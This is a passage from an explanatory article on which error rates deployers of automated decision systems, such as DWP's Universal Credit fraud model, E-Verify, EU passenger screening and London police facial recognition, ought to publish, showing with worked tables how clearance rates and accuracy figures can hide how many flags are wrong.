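# Which error metrics deployers of automated adjudication systems should have to disclose

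## What an automated adjudication system decides and how its errors are counted

An automated adjudication system is software that makes, or in practice settles, a consequential judgment about an individual, such as whether a claimant has committed fraud or a patient qualifies for a treatment. Governments, insurers and online platforms use these systems when they have far more cases than staff could examine by hand. The systems flag some people they should have cleared and clear others they should have flagged. Statisticians describe these mistakes with several different rates, which can range from under 2% to 80% for the same system. A law requiring operators to publish "the error rate" would therefore accomplish little unless it specified which rate to publish.

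Detecting benefit fraud is a typical use of these systems. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit in the UK, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these requests through a machine-learning model. According to the department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and staff review the requests with the highest risk.

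In American health insurance, the judgment is usually whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under prior authorization, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, 99% of enrollees need prior authorization for some services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Traditional Medicare used it sparingly until January 2026, when a pilot called WISeR extended it to more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private technology companies review the requests. The Medicare agency, CMS, invited them to use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

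On online platforms, an automated adjudication system decides whether an account belongs to a spammer, a fraudster or someone who has broken the rules on abuse. The software scores the account's activity and can suspend the account within seconds, and an employee might not look at the case unless the user appeals.

DWP's position is that software that only selects people for a check does not adjudicate. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year and what proportion staff had upheld. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave neither number and said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the Advances model, which sends requests to staff who approve or decline a payment, not to fraud investigators. A month later DWP was testing another model,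 which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Whether a flag decides the case in practice depends on two things a deployer can measure: how often reviewers follow it and what happens to the person in the meantime.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people, and the provider is the one that builds or sells it. (American health writers also use "provider" to mean a doctor or hospital.) For the Advances model DWP is both, since its record lists no third party. In WISeR, different organisations hold the two roles. When Think Global Health, a health-policy magazine, put questions to the six vendors, the head of Humata Health replied that CMS tracks the volume of claims and the refusal rates across the programme, and Cohere Health also referred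 the questions to CMS. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats both developers and deployers as "decision-makers", which makes sense when the question is who has a motive for secrecy. The difference matters for counting errors because a provider can test its software on old cases, but the deployer decides whom to examine and what to do with a flag.

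### From data to appeal

When someone requests an advance, the Universal Credit system passes the live claim data to the model, and that data may already be wrong. A deployer can count these errors before any model runs by checking a sample of records against documents. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists inaccurate or incomplete data about the individual among the ways a decision goes wrong, alongside bad training data, software that misstates the rules, and staff who misread a recommendation. It adds that a probabilistic tool will produce some errors even when everyone has done everything perfectly.

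The model then turns the data into a score, which estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. A score of 10% is well calibrated if about one in ten requests with that score turn out to be fraudulent, but it is not yet right or wrong about the individual claimant.

The system flags any request that scores above a threshold. Flagged requests go to DWP staff, as the barristers' magazine Counsel describes, while requests that no fraud control picks out are typically paid the same day. At this point false positives and false negatives exist, but nobody can count them, and the deployer knows only how many people it has flagged.

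The first count comes from human review, in which a DWP employee looks at the available information and approves or declines the advance without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral. In its fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP treats a flag as correct if the employee refused payment. It divides the correct flags by all flags and calls the result the "true discovery rate", another name for predictive value. Because these requests were all flagged, they include no false negatives. To find those, DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk.

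So the department has the data for a full count of both errors, at least as its own reviewers judge them. Its headline performance figure is the ratio of the share of flagged requests that staff found fraudulent to the share in a control sample, which was 2.9. (DWP describes that sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This cannot mean half and half, since the ratio could then never exceed 2.) If the sample is representative of all requests, the ratio is what statisticians call lift, predictive value divided by prevalence, and the predictive value cannot be calculated from it without knowing the prevalence. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, a lift of 2.9 would mean that about 6% of flags were right; if 20% were fraudulent, 58% of flags would be right. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP has also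 told MPs that over three years its staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk. Those are true positives, but without the total number of flags, readers cannot tell whether they make up nearly all of the flags or a small fraction.

A system's measured error rate can depend on the stage at which the deployer counts. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched Child Benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The matching involved no risk score, but when a match passed some early checks, HMRC suspended the payment at once and asked for proof of residence afterwards. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives two predictive values for the same 2024 pilot. HMRC found the claimant ineligible in 61% of the enquiries it opened but in only 54% of the matches it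 investigated, because the matches include people whom staff removed before opening an enquiry, after finding evidence of a job in the UK.

For the 2025 rollout, HMRC dropped the upfront employment check, mainly because it had only temporary staff available. As a result, people whom the check would have cleared lost their payments before their eligibility was settled. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home overland through Ireland, so the matching software registered them as not having returned. HMRC confirmed 38% of investigated matches as ineligible, a lower share than in the earlier stage. It attributes the fall to letting people confirm eligibility by telephone, but the National Audit Office warns that the process changes make the two stages hard to compare. HMRC also ended payments to claimants who did not reply, so a termination does not prove that the match was right.

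Appeals are the last chance to find a wrong decision, and they reveal errors only in decisions that somebody contests. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded, according to KFF. Roughly 380,000 denials, about 9% of the total, were therefore reversed, while about 3.6 million were never appealed. These figures cover all determinations, whether or not software was involved. For 2025, Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports a denial rate of 12% and a reversal rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage insurers. Appeals are more limited in WISeR. A doctor whose request is denied can resubmit it, but can formally appeal only after going ahead without approval and being refused payment by Medicare, according to the National Law Review. If the patient gives up on the procedure,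 the case never appears in the appeal statistics.

### The benefit-claims example

An invented case with round numbers shows every cell at once. A benefits agency runs its system over 1,000,000 claims, which is roughly how many advance requests DWP's model scores in a year, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Of these claims, 5,000 are wrongful. The system flags 20,000 claims, of which 4,000 are wrongful and 16,000 are in order, and it misses the other 1,000 wrongful ones. For now, the example assumes that somebody knows the truth about each claim, though establishing it is hard in practice.

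| | Wrongful claims | Rightful claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 (true positives) | 16,000 (false positives) | 20,000 |
| Cleared | 1,000 (false negatives) | 979,000 (true negatives) | 980,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the basic metrics come from dividing some of these numbers by others.

| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
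| Prevalence | Share of all claims that are wrongful | 5,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Clearance rate | Share of all claims that the system does not flag | 980,000 / 1,000,000 | 98% |
| Accuracy | Share of all claims that the system classifies correctly | (4,000 + 979,000) / 1,000,000 | 98.3% |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrongful claims that the system flags | 4,000 / 5,000 | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of rightful claims that the system flags | 16,000 / 995,000 | 1.6% |
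| Specificity | Share of rightful claims that the system clears | 979,000 / 995,000 | 98.4% |
| Predictive value | Share of flagged claims that are wrongful | 4,000 / 20,000 | 20% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of cleared claims that are rightful | 979,000 / 980,000 | 99.9% |

Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and predictive value "precision". But in mammography, "recall" means the share of screened women whom the clinic calls back for more tests.

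The 16,000 rightful claimants whom the system flags are 1.6% of all rightful claimants and 80% of everyone flagged. Both percentages are correct, but an agency that wanted to reassure the public would publish the 1.6%. Unlike these two percentages, the clearance rate is something the agency can compute without knowing whether any flag was right, so it cannot show how many flags were wrong.

Accuracy can be high even when no wrongful claims are caught. If the agency switched the system off and flagged nobody, it would be right about all 995,000 rightful claims and wrong about the 5,000 wrongful ones. Its accuracy would be 99.5%, more than a percentage point higher than with the system on. This happens whenever the cases a system looks for are rare, because accuracy gives every error the same weight and rightful claims far outnumber wrongful ones.

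The labels "positive" and "negative" can mislead. In screening, a negative result means that the test found nothing, which is good news for the person. In ordinary speech, a negative decision is an unfavourable one. Some legal writers follow ordinary speech. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive if it benefits the person it concerns, so a rightful claimant who loses a benefit is a false negative in their article and a false positive in the tables above. They use the terms this way because they are interested in how people behave to get favourable decisions, and they acknowledge that the terminology is somewhat arbitrary. It is also easy to confuse. In their hiring example, they describe qualified candidates who got an interview as false positives, although these are true positives by their definition. A rule that required deployers to report "false negatives" without specifying the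 convention would produce two incompatible sets of numbers.

### Moving the threshold

The agency in the example could make its system stricter or more lenient by moving the score at which the system flags a claim, without changing the model. The numbers below for the higher and lower thresholds are invented, like the original ones, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Flagged | Rightly | Wrongly | Missed | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Predictive value | Clearance rate |
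|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 0.3% | 50% | 99.4% |
| As in the example | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 1.6% | 20% | 98% |
| Lower | 60,000 | 4,600 | 55,400 | 400 | 92% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 94% |

Lowering the threshold from the higher value to the one in the example catches 1,000 more wrongful claims but flags 13,000 more rightful claimants, or 13 for each additional wrongful claim caught. Lowering it again to the lowest value catches another 600 wrongful claims and flags another 39,400 rightful claimants, or about 66 for each. The ratio worsens because the system flags the highest-scoring claims first, and wrongful claims make up a smaller share of those with lower scores. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so to reduce both the agency needs a better score or more information about the claims.

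Choosing a threshold means deciding how many wrongly flagged claimants to accept for each caught claim. That depends on what a flag does to a person and how much money a missed claim loses, and the table shows neither. Accuracy doesn't help with the choice. At the higher threshold the system makes 5,000 errors (3,000 wrong flags and 2,000 missed claims), so its accuracy is 99.5%, the same as if it flagged nobody.

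## Why the share of people cleared does not show how many were wrongly flagged

Some of the people a system clears are ones it should have flagged, so the clearance rate adds true negatives and false negatives together:

clearance rate = (true negatives + false negatives) / everyone examined = 1 − (flags / everyone examined)

The clearance rate is calculated from the total number of flags, without separating correct ones from wrong ones. It would stay the same even if a system replaced every correct flag with a wrong one.

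The table below keeps the totals from the benefit-claims example (1,000,000 claims, 5,000 of them wrongful, and 20,000 flags) and varies only the number of correct flags.

| Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrongful claims missed | Predictive value | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0% | 98% |
| 100 | 19,900 | 4,900 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 98% |
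| 5,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 25% | 98% |

With no correct flags, the system flags 20,000 rightful claimants and misses every wrongful claim, while with 5,000 correct flags it catches every wrongful claim. The row with 100 correct flags shows what the agency could expect if it picked 20,000 claims at random, since one claim in 200 is wrongful. A system with a 98% clearance rate can therefore do no better than chance, or even worse.

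Changes in the clearance rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 4,000 of the agency's 20,000 flags are correct. The agency then drops 10,000 flags and reports that its clearance rate has improved from 98% to 99%. If all the dropped flags were wrong, the predictive value has doubled from 20% to 40%. If they included all 4,000 correct ones, it has fallen to zero.

### What the clearance rate does establish

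The clearance rate limits how many people can be wrongly flagged, because a system cannot wrongly flag more people than it flags. If it clears 98% of a million claims, at most 20,000 claimants can be wrongly flagged. If it clears 99.99%, the maximum is 100, and for some purposes that is all anyone needs to know. But the clearance rate does not show what share of the flags are wrong, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

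An estimate of prevalence from outside the system makes it possible to say more. The system cannot correctly flag more wrongful claims than exist. With 5,000 wrongful claims and 20,000 flags, at least 15,000 flags must be wrong, however good the software is. Dividing both numbers by the million claims examined gives the general rule:

predictive value ≤ prevalence / flag rate

Here the flag rate is 2% and the prevalence is 0.5%, so the predictive value can be at most 25%. It is actually 20%. A journalist could calculate this upper limit from only the agency's clearance rate and a credible estimate of how common fraud is.

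The rule is useful only when a system flags more claims than are wrongful. If 3% of claims were wrongful, there would be 30,000 wrongful claims, so all 20,000 flags could be correct and the formula would give a meaningless cap of 150%. The cap is also only as accurate as the prevalence estimate. If prevalence were 1% instead of 0.5%, the cap would rise to 50% and the minimum number of wrong flags would fall to 10,000. The estimate has to come from something like a full investigation of randomly chosen claims. If an agency instead counted all 20,000 flagged claims as wrongful, it would get a prevalence of 2% and a cap of 100%.

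### E-Verify

E-Verify is the US government's online system for checking whether a newly hired employee may work in the country. The employer enters the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status, and software compares them with Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalised citizens, with Department of Homeland Security records. If the software cannot confirm the worker, it issues a "tentative nonconfirmation", or mismatch, which the worker has eight business days to contest. An unresolved mismatch becomes a "final nonconfirmation", after which the employer must dismiss the worker or risk penalties for knowingly employing someone without permission. For people who are allowed to work, both findings are false positives, and a final nonconfirmation can lead to their dismissal.

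Employers ran about 43.5 million E-Verify checks in fiscal 2024, and the system automatically confirmed about 98.3% of them, The Independent reported from Homeland Security statistics. NumbersUSA (2025), a group that campaigns for lower immigration, presents this clearance rate as an accuracy rate. In a factsheet updated in March 2026, it answers the question "What is the E-Verify Accuracy Rate?" by saying that the system automatically verifies 98.32% of queries.

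This number misstates accuracy in both directions. It counts every confirmation as a success, including those of unauthorised workers who used someone else's identity, so E-Verify would have an "accuracy rate" of 100% if it confirmed everybody. Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), the most recent independent evaluation, cites the research firm's earlier estimate that about half of all unauthorised workers obtained a confirmation by fraud. The number also counts every mismatch as a failure, even when E-Verify has correctly flagged an unauthorised worker, which is the programme's purpose.

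Jenks's testimony to a House subcommittee, *E-Verify* (2025), gives a fuller breakdown of the same year. Jenks is policy director of the Immigration Accountability Project and wants the check to be mandatory for all employers. Her counts add up to 729,070 mismatches.

| Outcome of the mismatch, fiscal 2024 | Checks | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Worker later confirmed as authorised | 72,121 | 9.9% |
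| Worker did not contest | 234,660 | 32.2% |
| Worker found to be unauthorised | 7,323 | 1.0% |
| Unresolved or still in process | 414,966 | 56.9% |

The government established that 72,121 of these workers were authorised to work and that 7,323 were not. For the other 89% of mismatches, the outcome does not show whether the worker was authorised. The clearance rate is 98.3% either way, but the predictive value of a mismatch could be anywhere from 1%, if all of those workers were authorised, to 90%, if none were.

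Among the mismatches that ended in a decision about the worker's status, nine out of ten were wrong. That figure greatly overstates the problem, because people who know they are allowed to work have the most reason to contest a mismatch. The cap set by the prevalence of unauthorised workers doesn't narrow the range either. If Westat's estimate is right and half of unauthorised workers get through, there are roughly twice as many of them as the system catches. In 2009 they would have made up about 4% of all checks, more than the share that ended in a mismatch.

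### The independent evaluations

Westat tried to estimate what happened to the workers who never contested being flagged. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs E-Verify, commissioned the study. It covered the 8.2 million cases employers submitted in fiscal 2009.

Westat's "erroneous TNC rate" is the share of workers eventually confirmed as authorised who first received a mismatch. It was 0.3% overall, 0.2% for citizens and 1.5% for noncitizens. Westat could calculate this rate directly from the records, but it leaves out authorised workers who never cleared their mismatch, so it understates the false positive rate.

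The other main measure, the "FNC accuracy rate", is the predictive value of a final nonconfirmation. Westat put it at 94%. Of about 190,000 final findings, it estimated that roughly 12,000 went to people who were allowed to work. (USCIS's own summary also gives 94%, but says that 176,000 of 191,000 findings were right, which would be 92%.)

Nobody had checked the status of those 190,000 people, so the estimate depends on a model. Westat assumed that employers properly informed 70% of the authorised workers who received a mismatch, and that 92% of the informed workers contested it successfully. Under these assumptions, 64.4% would be cleared and 35.6% would end up with a wrong final finding, or about 55 people for every 100 cleared. The exception was workers whose employer or school had sponsored their entry, all of whom Westat assumed had been informed.

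The result is sensitive to the share of authorised workers whom employers informed. If employers informed 50% rather than 70%, about 25,000 final findings were wrong and the predictive value was 87%. If they informed 90%, about 4,500 were wrong and the predictive value was 98%. I calculated these figures backwards from Westat's totals, ignoring the exception for sponsored workers. An earlier Westat evaluation implied worse odds for a wrongly flagged worker. According to the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* (2012), it estimated that 0.8% of authorised workers received a wrong mismatch, made up of 0.3% who corrected it and 0.5% who did not.

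More recent figures count only the mistakes that workers managed to correct. For fiscal 2017, the National Immigration Forum reports mismatches in 1.1% of 34.9 million cases. It also reports a USCIS figure that 0.15% of searches produced erroneous mismatches, which is about 14% of all mismatches. By 2024 that share was 10%, and the clearance rate had fallen from 98.9% to 98.3%. Someone who read the clearance rate as accuracy would conclude that the system had got worse. The falling share of corrected mismatches could mean that the flags had got better, or that fewer of the wrongly flagged workers contested them.

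Hahn (2025) testified at the same hearing as Jenks, representing the National Immigration Law Center, which opposes expanding the programme. In her testimony, *E-Verify*, she accepted that error rates had fallen since Westat's study but pointed out that no current, externally reviewed figure exists. The best estimate of how many final findings are wrong therefore describes workers in 2009.

### Are most mismatches correct or easily fixed?

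Congress set up E-Verify to reduce unauthorised employment, and an employer who receives a final nonconfirmation has to act on it as a finding about the worker. Someone flagged because she changed her name after marrying is therefore a false positive if she is still allowed to work, even though her records disagree. USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* argues that a mismatch a worker later resolves is not an error, because the system "accurately flagged a data mismatch". This is true if the question is whether two records agree, but by that standard hardly any flag could be wrong.

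Jenks argues that an uncontested mismatch "generally means" that the worker was unauthorised. Westat's estimates support this for most such mismatches. If Westat's assumptions still held in 2024, about 40,000 workers could have been confirmed but were not, in addition to the 72,121 who were confirmed after a mismatch. About 15% of all mismatches would then have been wrong. Jenks's claim is therefore probably correct, but this conclusion relies on a guess about employers' behaviour that is more than 15 years old, and about 112,000 mismatches would still have been wrong that year.

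If workers may not know they have been flagged, their failure to contest the flag is weak evidence that it was correct. In fiscal 2009, workers could learn of a mismatch only from their employer (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2019). Westat calculated that if employers had told all authorised workers about their mismatches and how to contest them, 99% of final findings would have been right instead of 94%. USCIS has since added email notices, but workers receive them only if they have given an email address and the employer has entered it.

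Jenks also attributes most errors to employers who mistype data or deny workers the chance to correct it, and to workers who have not updated their records. She may well be right about the causes, which matter for deciding who should fix the problem. They don't reduce the number of authorised workers whom the system flags. (Her testimony uses "false positives" for unauthorised workers whom E-Verify confirms, which are false negatives in the terms used here.)

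NumbersUSA responds that mismatches are simple to fix. This must be true for many workers, since 72,121 checks in 2024 ended in confirmation after a mismatch. But Hahn cites an analysis of 2012 cases in which more than a third of contested mismatches took longer than eight business days to resolve. She adds that workers cannot formally appeal a final nonconfirmation, although USCIS had listed developing a review process among its improvements after the Westat study.

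Visiting a Social Security office to resolve a mismatch has not always been enough to clear a worker. Westat found that Social Security staff often failed to record these visits. Of 7,700 successful contests at Social Security offices, 60% succeeded only because the software checked the records again before making the finding final. A fault also affected Social Security mismatches referred between 9 April and 5 May 2025. According to E-Verify (2025), the programme's website, some workers may have received a final nonconfirmation even though they had visited a Social Security office to resolve the mismatch.

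### "99.9% accurate"

An accuracy figure is more informative than a clearance rate because computing it requires comparing the system's decisions with the truth. It can still mislead readers about how likely a flag is to be correct if the thing the system looks for is rare.

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a police unit in each member state. Software compares the data with law-enforcement databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel, such as an unusually long and expensive route. Staff must review every match before passing it to the police, customs or border guards. If the system is 99.9% accurate, it would produce 500,000 false positives a year, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025).

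A system that examines 500 million passengers with an error rate of 0.1% makes 500,000 errors. These could be false positives or false negatives, but there cannot be more false negatives than there are offenders among the passengers. If one passenger in 100,000 were a terrorist or serious criminal (an invented figure), there would be 5,000 offenders. Even if the system missed all of them, it would still have flagged 495,000 innocent passengers.

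The estimate assumes a passenger total, an accuracy and a very low prevalence. It treats every journey as a separate case, so a frequent flyer could account for several of the 500,000, and it counts the software's matches before any human review. Most importantly, the 99.9% accuracy is hypothetical. Wernick and colleagues note that the law keeps the system's real accuracy secret.

Someone who hears "99.9% accurate" may conclude that a flagged passenger is 99.9% likely to be an offender. This mistake, called the base rate fallacy, ignores how rare offenders are. With sensitivity and specificity both at 99.9%, the system in the example would flag 4,995 of the 5,000 offenders and about 500,000 innocent passengers. Its predictive value, the share of flagged passengers who are offenders, would be about 1%.

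The digital-rights network EDRi has published a smaller example, in which a system with 99% accuracy screens a million people, 100 of whom are terrorists. It flags 99 of the terrorists and 9,999 other people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged are terrorists. In the same population, 99.9% accuracy would raise that share to about 9%, and 99.99% would raise it to about 50%, so EDRi goes too far when it concludes that better accuracy cannot solve the problem. But for half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the prevalence, which is very demanding when the prevalence is one in 10,000.

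### What the passenger data show

In a review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) reported that automated processing had flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 for further examination, and that 0.11% went on to the authorities after human review. It concluded that the systems "deliver targeted results" and spare the vast majority of travellers. This argument again relies on the clearance rate, here 99.41%.

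The difference between the two percentages shows that reviewers discarded matches for 0.48% of passengers. If they were right, the software was at most about 99.5% accurate, and the assumed 99.9% was too high. For 500 million passengers, 0.48% would be 2.4 million discarded matches, almost five times the estimate of 500,000. In the opinion *Is the Passenger Name Record Directive Valid?*, Korff (2021), a human-rights lawyer who considers the directive unlawful, put the number of innocent travellers wrongly labelled by the more complex criteria at tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands. That estimate covers only one part of the screening.

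The Commission's percentages also show that reviewers threw out at least four in five matches. *On Flights, Rock Concerts and the Needle in a Haystack* (Thönnes, 2021) reports that a judge at the EU's Court of Justice raised this at a hearing in July 2021. He cited a false-positive rate above 81% and doubted that anyone would welcome a PCR test with a "sensitivity" of 19%. His point was sound, but the 19% is a predictive value rather than a sensitivity. It is also an upper limit, since some of the matches that survived review may have been wrong too. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody has counted the offenders the system missed. Roughly 0.5% of innocent passengers were wrongly flagged. The Commission's representative replied that mathematics has its limits and that "the legislator is not required to conduct mathematical demonstrations".

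The court upheld the directive in June 2022 but limited how states may apply it. The court noted that five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis had been wrongly identified, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the court acknowledged a "fairly substantial number" of false positives but held that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human review that follows.

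A passenger may never notice any consequences from a match that an official discards at a desk, so the matches that survive review matter more. Thönnes cites figures that the German federal police reported to a court in Wiesbaden. The software produced 237,643 database matches from 31.6 million passenger records, and reviewers discarded all but 910. Of those 910, 396 turned out to concern the wrong person.

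## False positive rate and predictive value, overall and by group

Of the 910 matches that German reviewers let through, 396 (44%) were wrong. Those errors amounted to about 0.001% of the 31.6 million passenger records that the software examined. A deployer can also divide the errors by the number of people the system should have cleared, which gives the false positive rate.

In the benefit-claims example, the agency wrongly flags 16,000 claimants.

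| Wrong flags as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone examined | 16,000 / 1,000,000 | 1.6% |
| Everyone who should be cleared | 16,000 / 995,000 | 1.6% |
| Everyone flagged | 16,000 / 20,000 | 80% |

An agency planning its budget needs the share of everyone examined who are wrongly flagged, because multiplying it by next year's claims gives the number of wrong flags to expect. A rightful claimant wants to know how likely the system is to flag her, which is the false positive rate. The official reviewing her file already knows that the system flagged it, so he needs the probability that the flag is wrong, which is 80%, rather than the 1.6%. This probability is one minus the predictive value, and statisticians call it the false discovery rate.

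Wrong flags are almost the same share of all claims as of rightful claims here because almost every claim is rightful. If 400,000 of the million claims were wrongful, the same 16,000 wrong flags would be 1.6% of all claims but 2.7% of rightful ones.

Readers cannot infer a rate's denominator from its name. The EU judge who objected to a "false-positive rate" above 81% divided false positives by matches. London's police publish a "false alert rate" that divides by faces scanned, and Britain's national measurement institute uses the same term for a rate that leaves out people on the watchlist. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify the denominator as well as the name.

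### Calculating predictive value

Predictive value follows from sensitivity, the false positive rate and prevalence. The share of all people whom the system flags correctly is the prevalence times the sensitivity. The share it flags wrongly is the rest of the population times the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

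The table shows results for 100,000 people at three levels of prevalence, using the 80% sensitivity and 1.6% false positive rate from the benefit-claims example.

| Prevalence | True cases | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,440 | 85% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,584 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 1,598 | 4.8% |

The number of correct flags falls a hundredfold, while the number of wrong flags hardly changes because most people are innocent in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the system would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in every 11,000 innocent people, for nine in ten flags to be correct.

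The same formula is easier to use with odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

At a prevalence of 1%, there is one true case for every 99 innocent people. The system flags 80% of true cases and 1.6% of innocent people, so it is 50 times as likely to flag a true case. That gives 50 correct flags for every 99 wrong ones, so about one flag in three is correct. A provider can estimate the factor of 50 by testing its software. The starting odds, here 1 to 99, depend on whom the deployer examines, and ignoring them is known as the base rate fallacy.

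### Why a provider's test result is not enough

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of photographs and alerts the police if a similarity score exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test of one such product. The laboratory used video from 2022, in which 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each.

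The testers measured sensitivity by putting the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist along with about 180,000 police custody images. They measured the false positive rate by removing the volunteers' photographs and running the same video again. Each walk therefore counted once as a true case and once as an innocent passer-by's. The testers discarded any alerts for the roughly 132,000 members of the public who also passed the cameras.

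At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, sensitivity was 89% and there were seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks. Because each additional photograph is another chance of a false match, the laboratory assumed that a watchlist a tenth as long would produce a tenth as many false alerts. For a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, it expected one false alert for every 5,700 innocent people.

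The laboratory did not report a predictive value and could not have calculated a useful one, because the testers decided how many of the walkers were on the watchlist. On the street, with a watchlist of 18,000, these error rates would give a predictive value of 84% if one passer-by in 1,000 were on the list, 34% if one in 10,000 were, and 5% if one in 100,000 were. A university that buys an AI-writing detector has the same problem, because the vendor doesn't know how many of the university's students cheat.

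Sensitivity and the false positive rate can also change outside the laboratory. Average sensitivity ranged from 84% on one day of filming to 93% on another. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, while a suspect's custody photograph may be years old. The police also choose the threshold. Lowering it from 55 to 45 raised sensitivity to 94%, but with a watchlist of 18,000 it also increased the expected false alerts to one for every 830 innocent people. A provider's test result is therefore useful only if the deployer knows which settings produced it, and the deployer still has to supply the prevalence.

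### Facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses facial recognition software from NEC. Its watchlist contains about 17,000 people, mostly drawn from custody images, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner gave the newest annual count, which was 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. That is at most 0.0004% of faces, or one in 250,000.

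The force's last annual report, which covers the year to September 2025, gives similar results. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) publicises a false alert rate of 0.0003%, based on 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. It doesn't give the total number of alerts, but it reports that the deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. The Met chose the more flattering denominator, faces scanned, but here the share of alerts that were false also supports its claim that the technology is accurate.

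The rate per face would have looked just as good if almost every alert had been wrong. Two pilots show this:

| Pilot | Faces scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Croydon | Over 470,000 | 1 | At least 173 | 0.0002% | At most 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, London stations | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003% | 100% |

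The Croydon figures come from Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026), which reports 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The minimum number of correct alerts is again based on the assumption of one per arrest. The station figures come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which cites the newspaper Metro. Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* reports that the transport police also use NEC software, but it may not be the same version.

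One alert is far too few to estimate the predictive value at the stations. But the rates per face alone make the two pilots look about equally successful, when one led to 173 arrests and the other found nobody. Either few people on the watchlist passed through the stations or the software missed them. We can't tell which from the published counts, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past. For the same reason, we can't infer the sensitivity of the Met's system in the street from its false alert rate.

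People also disagree about what counts as a correct alert. The Met counts an alert as correct if the person matches the watchlist entry. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. That is consistent with the Met's figures, because the watchlist also includes people whom the police want to check for compliance with court orders. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. All 30 alerts may have been correct if the finding is "this person is on the watchlist", but only three were if it is "this person has broken a condition". A predictive value is meaningful only if the deployer states the finding it refers to.

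Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) gives enough data for readers to calculate error rates per face scanned or per alert. For each deployment, it lists the number of faces scanned, the size of the watchlist, the alerts and the outcomes, and it separates confirmed from unconfirmed alerts. On 12 December 2025, the cameras in Manchester city centre scanned 40,766 faces and produced 15 alerts, of which 13 were confirmed as true and two were classed as true but unconfirmed. The predictive value was therefore between 87% and 100%, depending on whether the two unconfirmed alerts were correct.

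### Licence plate readers in Roseville

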